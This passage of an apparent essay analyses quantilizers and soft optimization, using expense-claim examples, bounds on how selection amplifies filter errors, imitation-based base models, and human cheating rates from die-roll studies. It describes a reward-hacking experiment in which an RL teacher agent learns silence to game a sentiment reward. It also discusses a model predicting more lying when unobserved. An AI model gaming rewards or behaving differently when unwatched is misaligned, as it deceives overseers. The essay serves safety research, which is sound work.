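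The filtered expense claims fit this case, since the 5 remaining false claims outscore all the others. Although the filter removed nine out of ten false claims, best-of-N over the 770 claims that passed it still returns a false one about 6% of the time at N = 10, 48% at N = 100 and 96% at N = 500.

The theorem about large N gives a condition under which the probability of returning an unsafe answer tends to 1 as N grows. The condition is that there is a threshold, which may rise with N, such that the expected number of safe survivors above it goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe survivors above it grows without limit. This means that the unsafe survivors have the heavier upper tail of scores.

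This can happen even if the two groups are similar on average. Wachi and colleagues show that it happens whenever the errors in the score are more spread out among the unsafe survivors, provided that true rewards lie within a limited range and the errors have bell-curve tails. The largest of N such errors grows roughly as σ√(2 log N), where σ is their standard deviation. As N grows, the top score eventually comes from the group with the larger σ, however small that group is, although this may take an enormous number of draws.

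This can happen even when the filter and the score are accurate on average. One of their proofs uses two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe answer has probability ε, passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one. As ε shrinks, the typical errors of both the filter and the score shrink with √ε, but the chance of failure still reaches 95% after about 3/ε draws, which is 3,000 draws when ε is 0.1%.

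Selection can also work in the designer's favor, as when honest $300 flights outscore false $120 dinners. Wachi and colleagues offer a way to check which case applies by counting the safe and unsafe survivors above a high score threshold. If N draws contain on average at least 3 unsafe survivors above the threshold and at most 0.1 safe ones, the failure probability is at least 85%. If those numbers are reversed, it is at most 15%.

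An agent usually faces many kinds of situation, and the unsafe tail may be heavier in only some of them. If it is heavier in 20% of situations, the overall failure rate eventually reaches at least 20%, even if the other 80% are safe. For example, an expense agent might handle flights well but dinners very badly.

The theorems assume that the system filters independent draws once and then ranks them, so they don't cover an agent that repeatedly revises its plan in response to the score. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such an agent could amplify filter errors more strongly, but they have not shown this.

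### Limiting amplification

Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on N. Let γ′ be the filtered distribution, and measure how far a selection rule P concentrates on part of it by

C = Σ P(a)²/γ′(a).

C equals 1 for exact imitation of γ′ and grows as the rule favors fewer acts. (C − 1 is the χ², or chi-squared, divergence of P from γ′.) For any rule that picks only among acts that pass the filter,

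|probability of a violation − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ)).

A designer who keeps C small can thus draw as many samples as desired without letting the violation rate climb toward 1.

For a quantilizer the simpler bound κ/q is better. C is the coverage number from Huang and colleagues' result, which is 1/q for a quantilizer, so the χ² bound allows a violation probability of up to

κ + √((1/q − 1) · κ(1 − κ)).

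Subtracting κ from both this bound and κ/q, squaring, and cancelling common factors shows that κ/q is smaller exactly when κ(1 − q) < q(1 − κ), which simplifies to κ < q. If κ ≥ q, both bounds are at least 100%, so neither limits anything.

In the filtered expense population, κ is 0.65% and q is 0.1. The κ/q bound is 6.5%, which is also the actual rate, while the χ² bound is about 25%. The χ² bound is looser because it uses only the average concentration, so it must also cover a rule that puts most of its extra probability on the violations, which a density cap prevents.

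The χ² bound is more useful for rules that have no known density cap. Wachi and colleagues propose a rule that clips scores to a fixed range and gives each act above a cut-off a weight that rises linearly with its clipped score, at a rate set by a parameter β. Their proof also shows that no weight can exceed 1 + (clipped range)/β, so this rule has a density cap too. With a range of 4 and β = 1, the cap is 5, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.2.

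Softened best-of-N, another option, draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score), instead of always returning the best. If scores lie between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds its KL divergence from the base distribution by the logarithm of N/(1 + (N − 1)exp(−βR)). (KL divergence is the average, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more likely a rule makes the acts it picks.) The quantity inside the logarithm is also a density cap, because the other N − 1 answers in the draw each have a weight of at least 1. As N grows, the cap levels off at exp(βR). With βR = 2.3, it stays just under 10 for any number of draws.

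None of these rules changes κ, and neither a density cap nor a small C identifies which of the surviving acts are bad. A gentler rule is also not always safer, because plain best-of-N can produce fewer violations when the safe acts have the heavier tail.

How large κ can be depends on the filter's errors. Suppose the filter rates each act from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and passes those rated at least b. An unsafe act gets through only if its rating is wrong by at least b, and errors that large can't be common if the average squared error is small. Wachi and colleagues derive

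κ ≤ (average squared error) / (b² × share of acts that pass).

If a filter has a typical error of 0.1 (an average squared error of 0.01), a threshold of 0.8 and a pass rate of 77%, κ is at most 2%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then commit a violation at most 20% of the time.

Raising the threshold also rejects more safe acts. With the same typical error, a threshold of 0.5 accepts unsafe acts making up at most 4% of γ and rejects safe acts making up at most 4%. A threshold of 0.8 lowers the first limit to 1.6% but raises the second to 25%. These are worst cases, and a real filter may do much better, but past some point a stricter filter mostly rejects safe acts.

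### Reweighting by distance from the prohibition

A filter is reweighting with a weight of 0 for flagged acts and 1 for the rest. In the expense example, the designer could instead multiply the probability of every permitted claim by 0.95, every stretched claim by 0.4 and every false claim by 0.1. The top tenth would again be 6.5% violations and 93.5% borderline acts. The density cap would be slightly lower, at 12.3 instead of 13, because no single act gains as much. In practice, unlike a filter, nonzero weights never rule out a good act that someone flagged by mistake.

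Weights can also vary smoothly with an act's distance from the prohibition, d(a), which is larger on the safer side. One such scheme multiplies each base probability by exp(λd(a)) for some λ > 0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes exponential weights, applied to a reward, as optimal under a limit on KL divergence. Applied to distance, they raise the average distance by a given amount with the smallest possible KL divergence from γ.

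A simple model shows how much reweighting is needed. Suppose the score U and the distance d each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of −0.5, so higher-scoring acts tend to lie closer to the prohibition. The top tenth of a standard normal averages about 1.755, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises the mean score by that much and lowers the mean distance by 0.5 × 1.755, or about 0.88 standard deviations.

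Multiplying by exp(λd) shifts the mean distance by λ and the mean score by −0.5λ, without changing the spread. Reweighting first and then selecting the top tenth therefore gives

mean distance = λ − 0.88, and mean score = 1.755 − 0.5λ.

With λ = 0.88, the chosen acts are on average as far from the prohibition as ordinary human acts, but their mean score drops from 1.75 to 1.32.

Suppose 5% of human acts violate the prohibition, which puts its boundary at d = −1.645. Selection alone raises the violation rate to about 19%. Reweighting with λ = 0.88 and then selecting gives about 3%, a little below the human rate, because selection also narrows the spread of distances. A designer could get the same mean score of 1.32 without reweighting by raising q to about 0.23, but the mean distance would then be −0.66 and the violation rate about 14%. In this model, reweighting therefore reduces violations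 more for the same loss of score.

The model's assumptions favor reweighting, because they include that the designer can measure d and that d and U are related in the same way everywhere. If only the very highest scores come from acts near the prohibition, λ would have to be larger. Some borderline acts have no obvious distance. A claim for $59.90 is ten cents from a $60 limit, but nobody can say how many units separate dinner with an old friend from dinner with a client. An act can also be very close to a rule and do no harm, like the $59.90 claim, and reducing its weight then has a downside without preventing any harm.

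### Why the weights need a cap

Exponential weights have no upper limit, so they remove the density cap. In the normal model with λ = 0.88, reweighting makes an act at d = 3 about 9.5 times as likely, and an act at d = 4 about 23 times as likely. Selecting the top tenth can multiply these figures by another 10. Without the cap, there is no guarantee against an unknown harm that happens to lie far from the known prohibition.

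One such harm is an employee secretly recording every client dinner to prove that it took place. Hardly anyone does this, but it is about as far from filing a false claim as possible, so a designer who rewards distance from false claims without limit makes it far more likely.

The remedy is to cap the weights. Let w(a) be any non-negative weight that never exceeds w_max, and let w̄ be its average under γ. The reweighted probability of an act is γ(a)w(a)/w̄, so quantilizing afterward gives

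P(a) ≤ γ(a) · w_max/(w̄q),

and the expected hidden cost is at most w_max/(w̄q) times the human average. For a filter, w_max = 1 and w̄ = 1 − δ, which gives back the earlier result.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proves a general form of this bound. For any rule that multiplies γ by a weight and rescales, the expected cost is at most the expected cost under γ times the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight. Gillen treats the inverse of that ratio as a generalized q. This generalized q is 0.077 for a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth after the 23% filter, and zero for uncapped exponential weights.

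Suppose the designer uses the weight exp(0.88 × d) up to d = 1, one standard deviation above the average, and holds it constant beyond that. The largest weight is then about twice the average weight, so the density cap at q = 0.1 is about 20. Keeping the top fifth instead of the top tenth brings it back to 10. Before selection, the capped weights shift the mean distance by 0.60, compared with 0.88 without the cap, so most of the benefit remains.

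Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal, describes a smooth approximation of a quantilizer that weights each course of action by an S-shaped function of its total reward. The function rises from 0 to 1 around a threshold, which in effect caps the reward there. Kolb contrasts this with the exponential weight used in standard methods, which keeps growing with reward. The same function would work for distance, since no weight can exceed 1.

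### Cutting off the top

Filters and distance weights both require someone to state the prohibition, but a cruder method uses only the score and excludes the highest-scoring actions. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair (2023) asked why a quantilizer should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, since the most extreme actions are the ones people worry about. He also asked why it should sample at all instead of taking the action at the 99th percentile.

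Sampling from a band keeps the density cap, at 1 divided by the band's width, but taking a single action does not. A band of width q below the top has the same cap as the top fraction q and a lower average score. If the designer has no idea where the harm lies, cutting off the top therefore lowers the average score without adding protection. It helps only if the designer has some reason to think the highest-scoring actions are worse than those just below them.

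AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* similarly says that this cutoff would probably help in practice, but that it is hard to prove anything about it without extra assumptions about the score or the distribution of actions.

In Gillen's results, the best rule depends on the assumptions. If all that is known is a limit on the gap between the score and the true value, averaged over γ, the best rule is always a quantilizer. Gillen also considers an agent with a probability distribution over the true value and a limit on how badly that distribution fits, averaged over γ. The best rule then sometimes cuts off the top, where the estimates are too noisy to trust.

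One reply to Altair adds that a designer who knew exactly how the errors are distributed could calculate the best percentile and always take that action. The answer can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution. According to another reply, the cut-off is acceptable for jobs like stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and the danger is all in freak cases at the 99.99th. But it probably doesn't carry over to curing cancer, which needs something people are unlikely to do. The same reply adds that a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row don't make a 99th-percentile plan.

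Common violations create a more basic difficulty, because a small cut from the top leaves many of them in place. In the unfiltered expense population, the top 1% is 10 false claims. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles leaves 40 false claims and 50 stretched ones, so violations fall only from 50% to 44% of the sampled claims. To remove them all, the cut has to be at least as large as the share of violations in the population, which is 5% here.

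A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and in this population that would work surprisingly well. It skips exactly the 50 false claims and picks among 100 stretched ones, with a density cap of 10 and an average true value of $60. (A reply there doubted that a lower band would help much, because it would usually contain bad actions too.)

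Filtering first makes a small cut more effective. After the filter, the 5 remaining false claims are 0.65% of the population, so cutting the top 1% removes all of them and leaves only stretched claims. Both results depend on false claims having the highest scores. If honest $300 flights scored higher, the cut would remove flights and keep the false dinners.

*AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (AI Safety Camp, 2023) uses toy models to study when high scores are misleading. In one, the score is the true value plus a random error whose size varies a lot between actions. The actions with the highest expected true value have scores fairly near the middle. At very high scores, the expected true value falls back to the average because those scores are nearly all error. Removing only the top 1% of actions by score would be far too little filtering in this model.

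In another model, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors come from several sources that each inflate the score by a different typical amount, so the expected true value dips at intermediate scores as well as at the top. Expense fraud could easily follow this pattern. If fake dinners add about $60 to a claim and fake hotel nights about $200, cutting off the top would remove the hotel nights but leave the dinners in the band the agent samples from.

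## When the base distribution is a learned model of people

Filters, weights and cut-offs are all applied to γ, which the worked examples treat as known. In practice, a designer would train a model to predict what people do, and the agent would select from the model's predictions.

Let γ̂(a) be the probability the model gives to act a. The proof of the 1/q bound still works with γ̂ in place of γ, but it now limits the quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times the expected harm under the model's distribution, not under people's actual behavior. If people file false claims 5% of the time and the model predicts 8%, the limit on the quantilizer's probability of filing one at q = 0.1 is 80% instead of 50%. To guarantee a bound relative to people, the designer would need to know that the model never overestimates the probability of any act by more than some factor r. The quantilizer would then be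 at most r/q times as likely as people to take any given act.

Ordinary training doesn't provide such an r. The reason lies in the exact form of KL divergence, the log-scale average mentioned earlier. For two distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

KL(P‖Q) is an average over acts drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A quantilizer makes every act it keeps 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its divergence from that distribution is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. The order of P and Q matters because KL(P‖Q) is infinite if any act has positive probability under P and zero under Q, while acts possible only under Q don't make it infinite.

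Training a predictive model reduces KL(people‖model). Suppose people never do some act, but the model gives it a probability of 1% and scales all other probabilities down proportionally. KL(people‖model) is then only about 0.01 nats, so training hardly penalizes the mistake. But if that act has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it every time.

Current language models can differ greatly from people in how often they choose an act. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperate 20% to 50% of the time across studies. All twelve models fell outside that range, either cooperating far more often or never cooperating. If the base distribution is a model that never cooperates,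 the quantilizer will always defect, whatever the value of q.

### Staying close to an imitator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by rewarding it. Developers of language models often add a penalty for KL divergence from a base model that predicts human text. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under such a penalty is the base model reweighted exponentially by reward. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as a closely related approach.

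They assume that the base model imitates people who are trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, but who needn't be good in every way. Even so, the agent and the people can each have a small divergence from the model while the agent's divergence from the people is infinite. In the example of the 1% error, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, yet does something the people never do.

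Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and updates the weights as it observes the person. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on maximizes the utility score U.
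3. Both programs fit all the data so far, so the data cannot favor either one. The second has a lower weight only because it is longer, by the Δ bits it takes to describe E, U and a target score.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the person starting to maximize U.
5. An agent that really does start maximizing U is at most Δ bits away from the imitator, however long it continues.

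E might be the first claim anyone files in a new currency. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. An agent can also imitate people perfectly until such an event occurs and use its whole KL allowance afterward.

A quantilizer that selects among whole courses of action has roughly the same problem once q falls to about 2^(−Δ). At q = 0.1, its allowance is only 3.3 bits. Describing an event and a score takes far more, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about a single selection at a moderate q. Twenty separate selections at q = 0.1 add up to 66 bits, which might be enough to cause the problem.

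The theorem is about acts the trusted person would never do. The model can produce false expense claims without any gap in its knowledge, because they are in its training data. New situations could still matter for borderline acts. When an employer introduces a new travel policy, no records show how people will stretch it, so the model has to spread its probability over the possibilities.

### The silent teacher

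Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, with Mixtral as its base model, and Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

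With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few lines, because after some silence Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget trying to reach the same pattern and only partly succeeded.

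GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which lowered the divergence allowed per token. Silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so the lower divergence per token did not protect against it.

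A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would have a q of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the model of it, although they did not measure the human rate. The theorem's dangerous policies are simple because they maximize reward. Silence is simple for some other reason, so the experiment leaves that step of the theory untested. Selection at 10 or 20 nats is also much stricter than keeping the top tenth.

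On a LessWrong page about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation was the weak point, arguing that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, because it is easy to reward curing malaria even if the cure involves steps no person would think of taking. A third suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to single tokens, since a silent teacher would look odd in a summary. That might catch silence, but a summary of a year's expense claims could look normal even if some of the claims were padded.

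### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

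Their toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent's habits. At one point the plausible models gave a certain kind of restaurant probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

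If the true model stays in the plausible set, which is very likely with suitable settings, the imitator never overestimates an act's probability. A quantilizer that uses these lowered probabilities has the original guarantee for human behavior, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, provided it treats the leftover probability as a request for help and doesn't distribute it among the acts. For false claims at q = 0.1, the limit is again 50%, because this method corrects for the model's errors but not for the false claims people make.

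Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound how likely a bad event becomes over t steps when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. If the event has probability p under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator is at most

t²s / (x − 3 ln ln(1 + e^(x/3)))³, where x = ln(t²s / 27p).

Here s depends on the number of possible acts, the prior weight on the true model, and α, a setting that controls how many models count as plausible. The bound falls toward zero as p does, but very slowly. Even for a single step with two possible acts, a prior weight of 0.5 and α = 0.05, s is 960,000, and the bound drops below 100% only if p is less than about 1 in 10⁴³. The bound therefore doesn't limit the probability of everyday violations.

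For a single choice, a much simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. If the demonstrator does an act with probability p, the imitator does it on its own with probability at most p. Asking for help with probability θ adds θp, so the total is at most p(1 + θ). If an employee files false claims 5% of the time, the probability of a false claim in one choice is at most 10%, and this bound falls to about 5% as requests for help become rare. The requests go to the employee whose habits are the problem, and they are probably most frequent for claims on which plausible models disagree, such as dinner with an old friend.

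Nobody yet knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and its guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models it starts with. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different design, which is also not computable as it stands. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats rewards as low as −L as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When its predicted value drops too low, it hands control to a mentor.

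If L is large enough, the agent's optimizing part never causes a simply described event before a mentor has caused it. It can cause the nth occurrence only if n·(log₂(n + 1))² exceeds a threshold proportional to L. With a threshold of 1,000, for example, the protection would end after 36 false claims. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that safety depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, a condition that ordinary employees would soon break.

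*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) considers imitation without any selection, and rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. One argument is that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler description of human conduct than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a good predictor has to fit all its data and could easily tell the two apart. This is consistent with the theorem about RL, because an imitator can give maximizing behavior a tiny probability, so that direct sampling almost never produces it but an optimizer selects for it. By the same reasoning, a good imitator of employees will pad its expense claims about as often as they do.

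### Asking for a good person

A designer can also choose whom the model imitates. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes giving a language model a prompt that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", states the task, and asks for a description of the plan. The model may instead imitate someone who only believes they are good.

Conditioning on a prompt is a form of reweighting. By Bayes' rule,

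γ̂(a | prompt) = γ̂(a) · Pr(prompt | a) / Pr(prompt),

so each act's weight is the probability that the prompt's description would accompany it. Suppose 60% of people who file permitted or stretched claims would call themselves good, and 50% of people who file false ones. Conditioning on "good" then lowers false claims only from 5% to 4.2%. If the description instead came from an auditor who applied it to 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, false claims would fall to 1.7%. Self-description probably does least for borderline acts, because someone who claims for dinner with an old friend may sincerely think it is allowed.

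Conditioning has a density cap of 1/Pr(prompt), because no weight can exceed 1. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) treats models like GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. If one document in a million contains the prompt, the cap relative to all human writing is a million. That comparison seems too crude for an expense agent, though, because most of a prompt's rarity comes from describing the situation, such as a dinner claim on a particular form. The fairer baseline is people already in that situation, and relative to them only the word "good" narrows the distribution.

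Jermyn also considers asking for someone "good and extremely capable". This gets better plans but raises the risk of bad outcomes, such as a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many samples and keeping the best adds the danger that the chosen text imitates a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. Selecting the best of 1,000 samples provides only about 10 bits of optimization but can multiply harm by 1,000, so Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model.

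The commenter who worried more about unsafe training distributions than about hard selection answered that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter said they are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need hard selection. For common violations, the two problems are hard to separate, because the limit β/q doubles whether the violation rate β doubles or q halves. But the comment is right that an unsafe distribution is a problem in itself, because raising q to 1 removes all the selection and still leaves a violation rate of β.

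Another commenter suggested training on records that include rewards, prompting for a reward in the top 5%, and using the results as new training data. The model's standard for good work would then rise, but its violations could also become more common. If the model learned each round's selected distribution exactly, an act that people do on one in 1,000 occasions could occur on 2% of occasions after one round and 40% after two.

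### When the prediction is nearly certain

Even a perfect model would be open to the earlier objection that near-certain predictions about one person leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. The person could deliberately choose at random to help the quantilizer, but it isn't clear how they should do this.

One answer is that people pass over many good plans because the plans didn't occur to them, not because they judged them bad. A designer could therefore vary the starting conditions slightly and collect the acts the model predicts. For example, the options might appear in a different order, the room might be a little warmer, or the person might have just thought of some random words. Some variations can lead to worse decisions, as when changing the temperature affects the choice of whether to wear a jacket, but the method may work if the designer picks suitable variations for each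 task. Another suggestion is to drop the model of people and give more probability to acts with a low measured impact.

For expense claims, small variations would probably produce more stretched claims than false ones. Someone who usually files correctly might claim a meal with the old friend if the form listed "business meals" first, but reordering the form wouldn't be enough to make them invent a client.

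Pooling many people also restores variety, but selection can then favor the people who commit violations. Suppose 50 employees out of 1,000 always file false claims, which recover the most money, and the rest never do. An agent that predicts each employee separately and files on that person's behalf produces false claims 5% of the time, whatever q is. An agent that pools all 1,000 and keeps the top tenth by money recovered produces them half the time. If the designer knows which employees are honest, the agent can avoid false claims by predicting one of them, but it then has almost nothing to select from.

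Current models simulate human behavior with too little variation, and not especially accurately. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a consistent finding that simulated survey respondents vary too little and caricature groups. In one dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the median spread of a model's predictions was 49% of the human spread, and for 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time. Matching the human average doesn't fix this. Moon, Kim and colleagues' *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared language models with people in an unpublished experiment on buying instant noodles. No model matched the human distribution of packs bought as closely as a baseline that pooled everyone's answers and ignored the experimental conditions.

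A narrow model tends to lose rare acts, including both unusual violations and the unusually good plans a quantilizer is supposed to find, and to give typical acts more probability. If people typically stretch a loosely worded dinner policy, such a model could predict a stretched claim nearly every time, and the top tenth of its predictions would look the same as the rest.

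## How often people bend rules, in experiments, audits and traffic

If a model predicts a stretched claim nearly every time, the model may be wrong about people, or people may really stretch their claims that often. Researchers can measure how often people break a given rule. The 1/q guarantee is useful only if this rate, β, is below q, because otherwise it doesn't limit the probability of a violation. The best estimates of β come from games in which people can lie for money and from random tax audits.

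### Inferring lies from totals

People usually hide their rule-breaking, so one popular experiment detects lying in a group without trying to identify the liars. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. They paid that many Swiss francs for a report of 1 to 5 and nothing for a 6. Nobody could check the reports, so no single report is evidence of a lie. But a fair die shows each number about one time in six, so if far more than a sixth of a large group report a 5, some of them are lying.

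Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond's *Preferences for Truth-telling* combines 429 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's *The Truth About Lies* pools 565 experiments of four types. In the simplest type, people flip a coin in private and win money if they report a particular side, such as heads. Honest people would report a win 50% of the time, but participants report one about 66% of the time on average.

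Those two numbers give three different rates of lying. Out of 100 people, about 50 really win and another 16 falsely say they did. Lies therefore make up 16% of all reports and 24% of reported wins (16 out of 66), and about 32% of the people who lost lied (16 out of 50). Gerlach and colleagues, using unrounded numbers, put this last rate at 31%.

Which of these matters for a quantilizer depends on what it knows when it chooses. If U is the money won and γ covers everyone's reports, a quantilizer with any q up to 0.66 picks at random among the reported wins, so 24% of its choices are lies. At q = 0.1 the guarantee would allow 100% lies, but honest wins pay as much as false ones and make up most of the reported wins. If the agent has instead flipped its own coin and lost, the relevant base distribution is what losers do, and about 31% of losers lie. The lie pays more than the truth, so a quantilizer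 with any q up to 0.31 lies every time.

### Full lies and partial lies

A coin flip can be misreported in only one way, but someone who rolls a 3 on a die can report a 4 instead of a 6. In the usual version of the die task, each point pays a dollar and honest reports average $3.50. Gerlach and colleagues calculate a pooled average equivalent to $4.24. The extra 74 cents per person could come from 15 people in 100 each adding about $5, or from 37 in 100 each adding $2.

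Gerlach and colleagues estimate how many people lie from reports of the lowest-paying number, which nobody has a reason to report falsely. If about 17% of people should roll it and only 8% report it, then about 53% of those who rolled it must have lied. The pooled estimate is 52%. This is probably too high for people in general, because those who roll the worst number have the most to gain from lying. If everyone who rolled anything below the best number lied at that rate, 43% of all reports would be false. The average overpayment implies that at least 15% are false, so β is between 15% and 43%.

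Partial lies matter here because selection treats them very differently from full ones. Here are two invented groups that both average about $4.24:

| | Everyone who lies reports a 6 | Everyone who lies reports a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lies | 30% of those who roll 1 to 5 | 44% of those who roll 1 to 4 |
| False reports, as a share of all reports | 25% | 30% |
| False reports among the reported 6s | 60% | 0% |

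A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only reported 6s from either group. It lies 60% of the time if it starts from the group that reports false 6s and never if it starts from the group that reports false 5s, even though the second group tells more lies.

Where real groups fall between these extremes depends on the task. Gerlach and colleagues note that die-roll experiments typically find at least some people who claim the maximum. In another task, people search grids of twelve numbers for the pair that adds up to 10, grade their own work and pay themselves for each grid solved. About 48% claim more than they solved, similar to the 52% for dice. But on average, people claim only 17% of the grids they failed to solve, and often few or none claim them all. In 91% of these experiments, nobody solved every grid, so a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

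Many people who cheat therefore seem to stop where they can still look honest, to others or to themselves. That keeps the largest lies rare in γ, but a quantilizer that ranks acts by money ranks them at the top. If 2% of people claim a perfect score that they didn't earn, and nobody earns one, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 makes that claim every time. A simple filter could remove perfect scores from γ, but most of the inflated claims would remain.

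### Why laboratory rates vary

Results varied widely around these averages. In some experiments, everyone cheated as much as possible, while in one, people claimed less than would be expected from honest reporting. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, and the usual corrections for it lower their estimate for coin flips. About 77% of the experiments used students, and laboratory experiments found more dishonesty than field studies. Data Colada, a blog that checks the statistics in behavioral research, argues that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully.

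This criticism seems right for β. A designer can't look up a general human rate of lying and use it for expense claims. The experiments are more informative about what raises or lowers the rate.

One such influence is whether anybody can find out. In the dice and grid experiments where researchers recorded each person's true result, the share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower than in the others, after adjusting for the type of task and the chance of honestly earning the top reward. Gerlach and colleagues think people avoid lies that others could expose. (The comparison isn't clean, because three-quarters of the grid experiments misled people into thinking that nobody was tracking them, and some participants may have been suspicious. Some apparent liars may also have miscounted.)

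If that explanation is right, a γ built from people who know they are being recorded will contain less lying than one built from the same people in private. This helps the designer as long as the agent keeps behaving as if someone were watching. A model trained on records of both observed and private behavior could learn the difference and predict more lying when nobody seems to be checking.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which cheating at dice in laboratory games predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. That suggests the same people tend to cheat inside and outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often they dodge fares.

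### When people hand the task to a machine

Köbis and colleagues ran the die task with 597 people, who each reported ten rolls for up to 6 cents a roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of these were honest. The others had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended heavily on how they gave it instructions:

- Some wrote an explicit rule for what to report after each possible roll, and about 75% of them were honest.
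- Some chose one of three example datasets to train the machine. In one dataset every report was true, in another some were inflated, and in the third every report was a 6. About 50% chose the honest data.
- Some set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose honesty.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that a dataset or a dial lets people get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to, so they can avoid feeling dishonest.

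The dataset and the dial closely resemble the two things a quantilizer's designer chooses, the base distribution γ and the utility function U. About half the participants knowingly chose training data that contained false reports, although nearly everyone who reported for themselves told the truth. The people who assemble a base distribution might therefore put more cheating into it than they would do themselves. But the participants were playing for only 6 cents a roll, and a company that has to answer to auditors has more reason to be careful.

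The experiment also shows how much β depends on which acts go into γ. A base distribution of reports that people made themselves would have a β of at most 5%, since only 5% of people cheated at all over their ten rolls. At q = 0.1, the 1/q guarantee would limit false reports to at most 50%. A base distribution of the rules people wrote for machines would have a β of about 25%, so at the same q the guarantee would give no limit.

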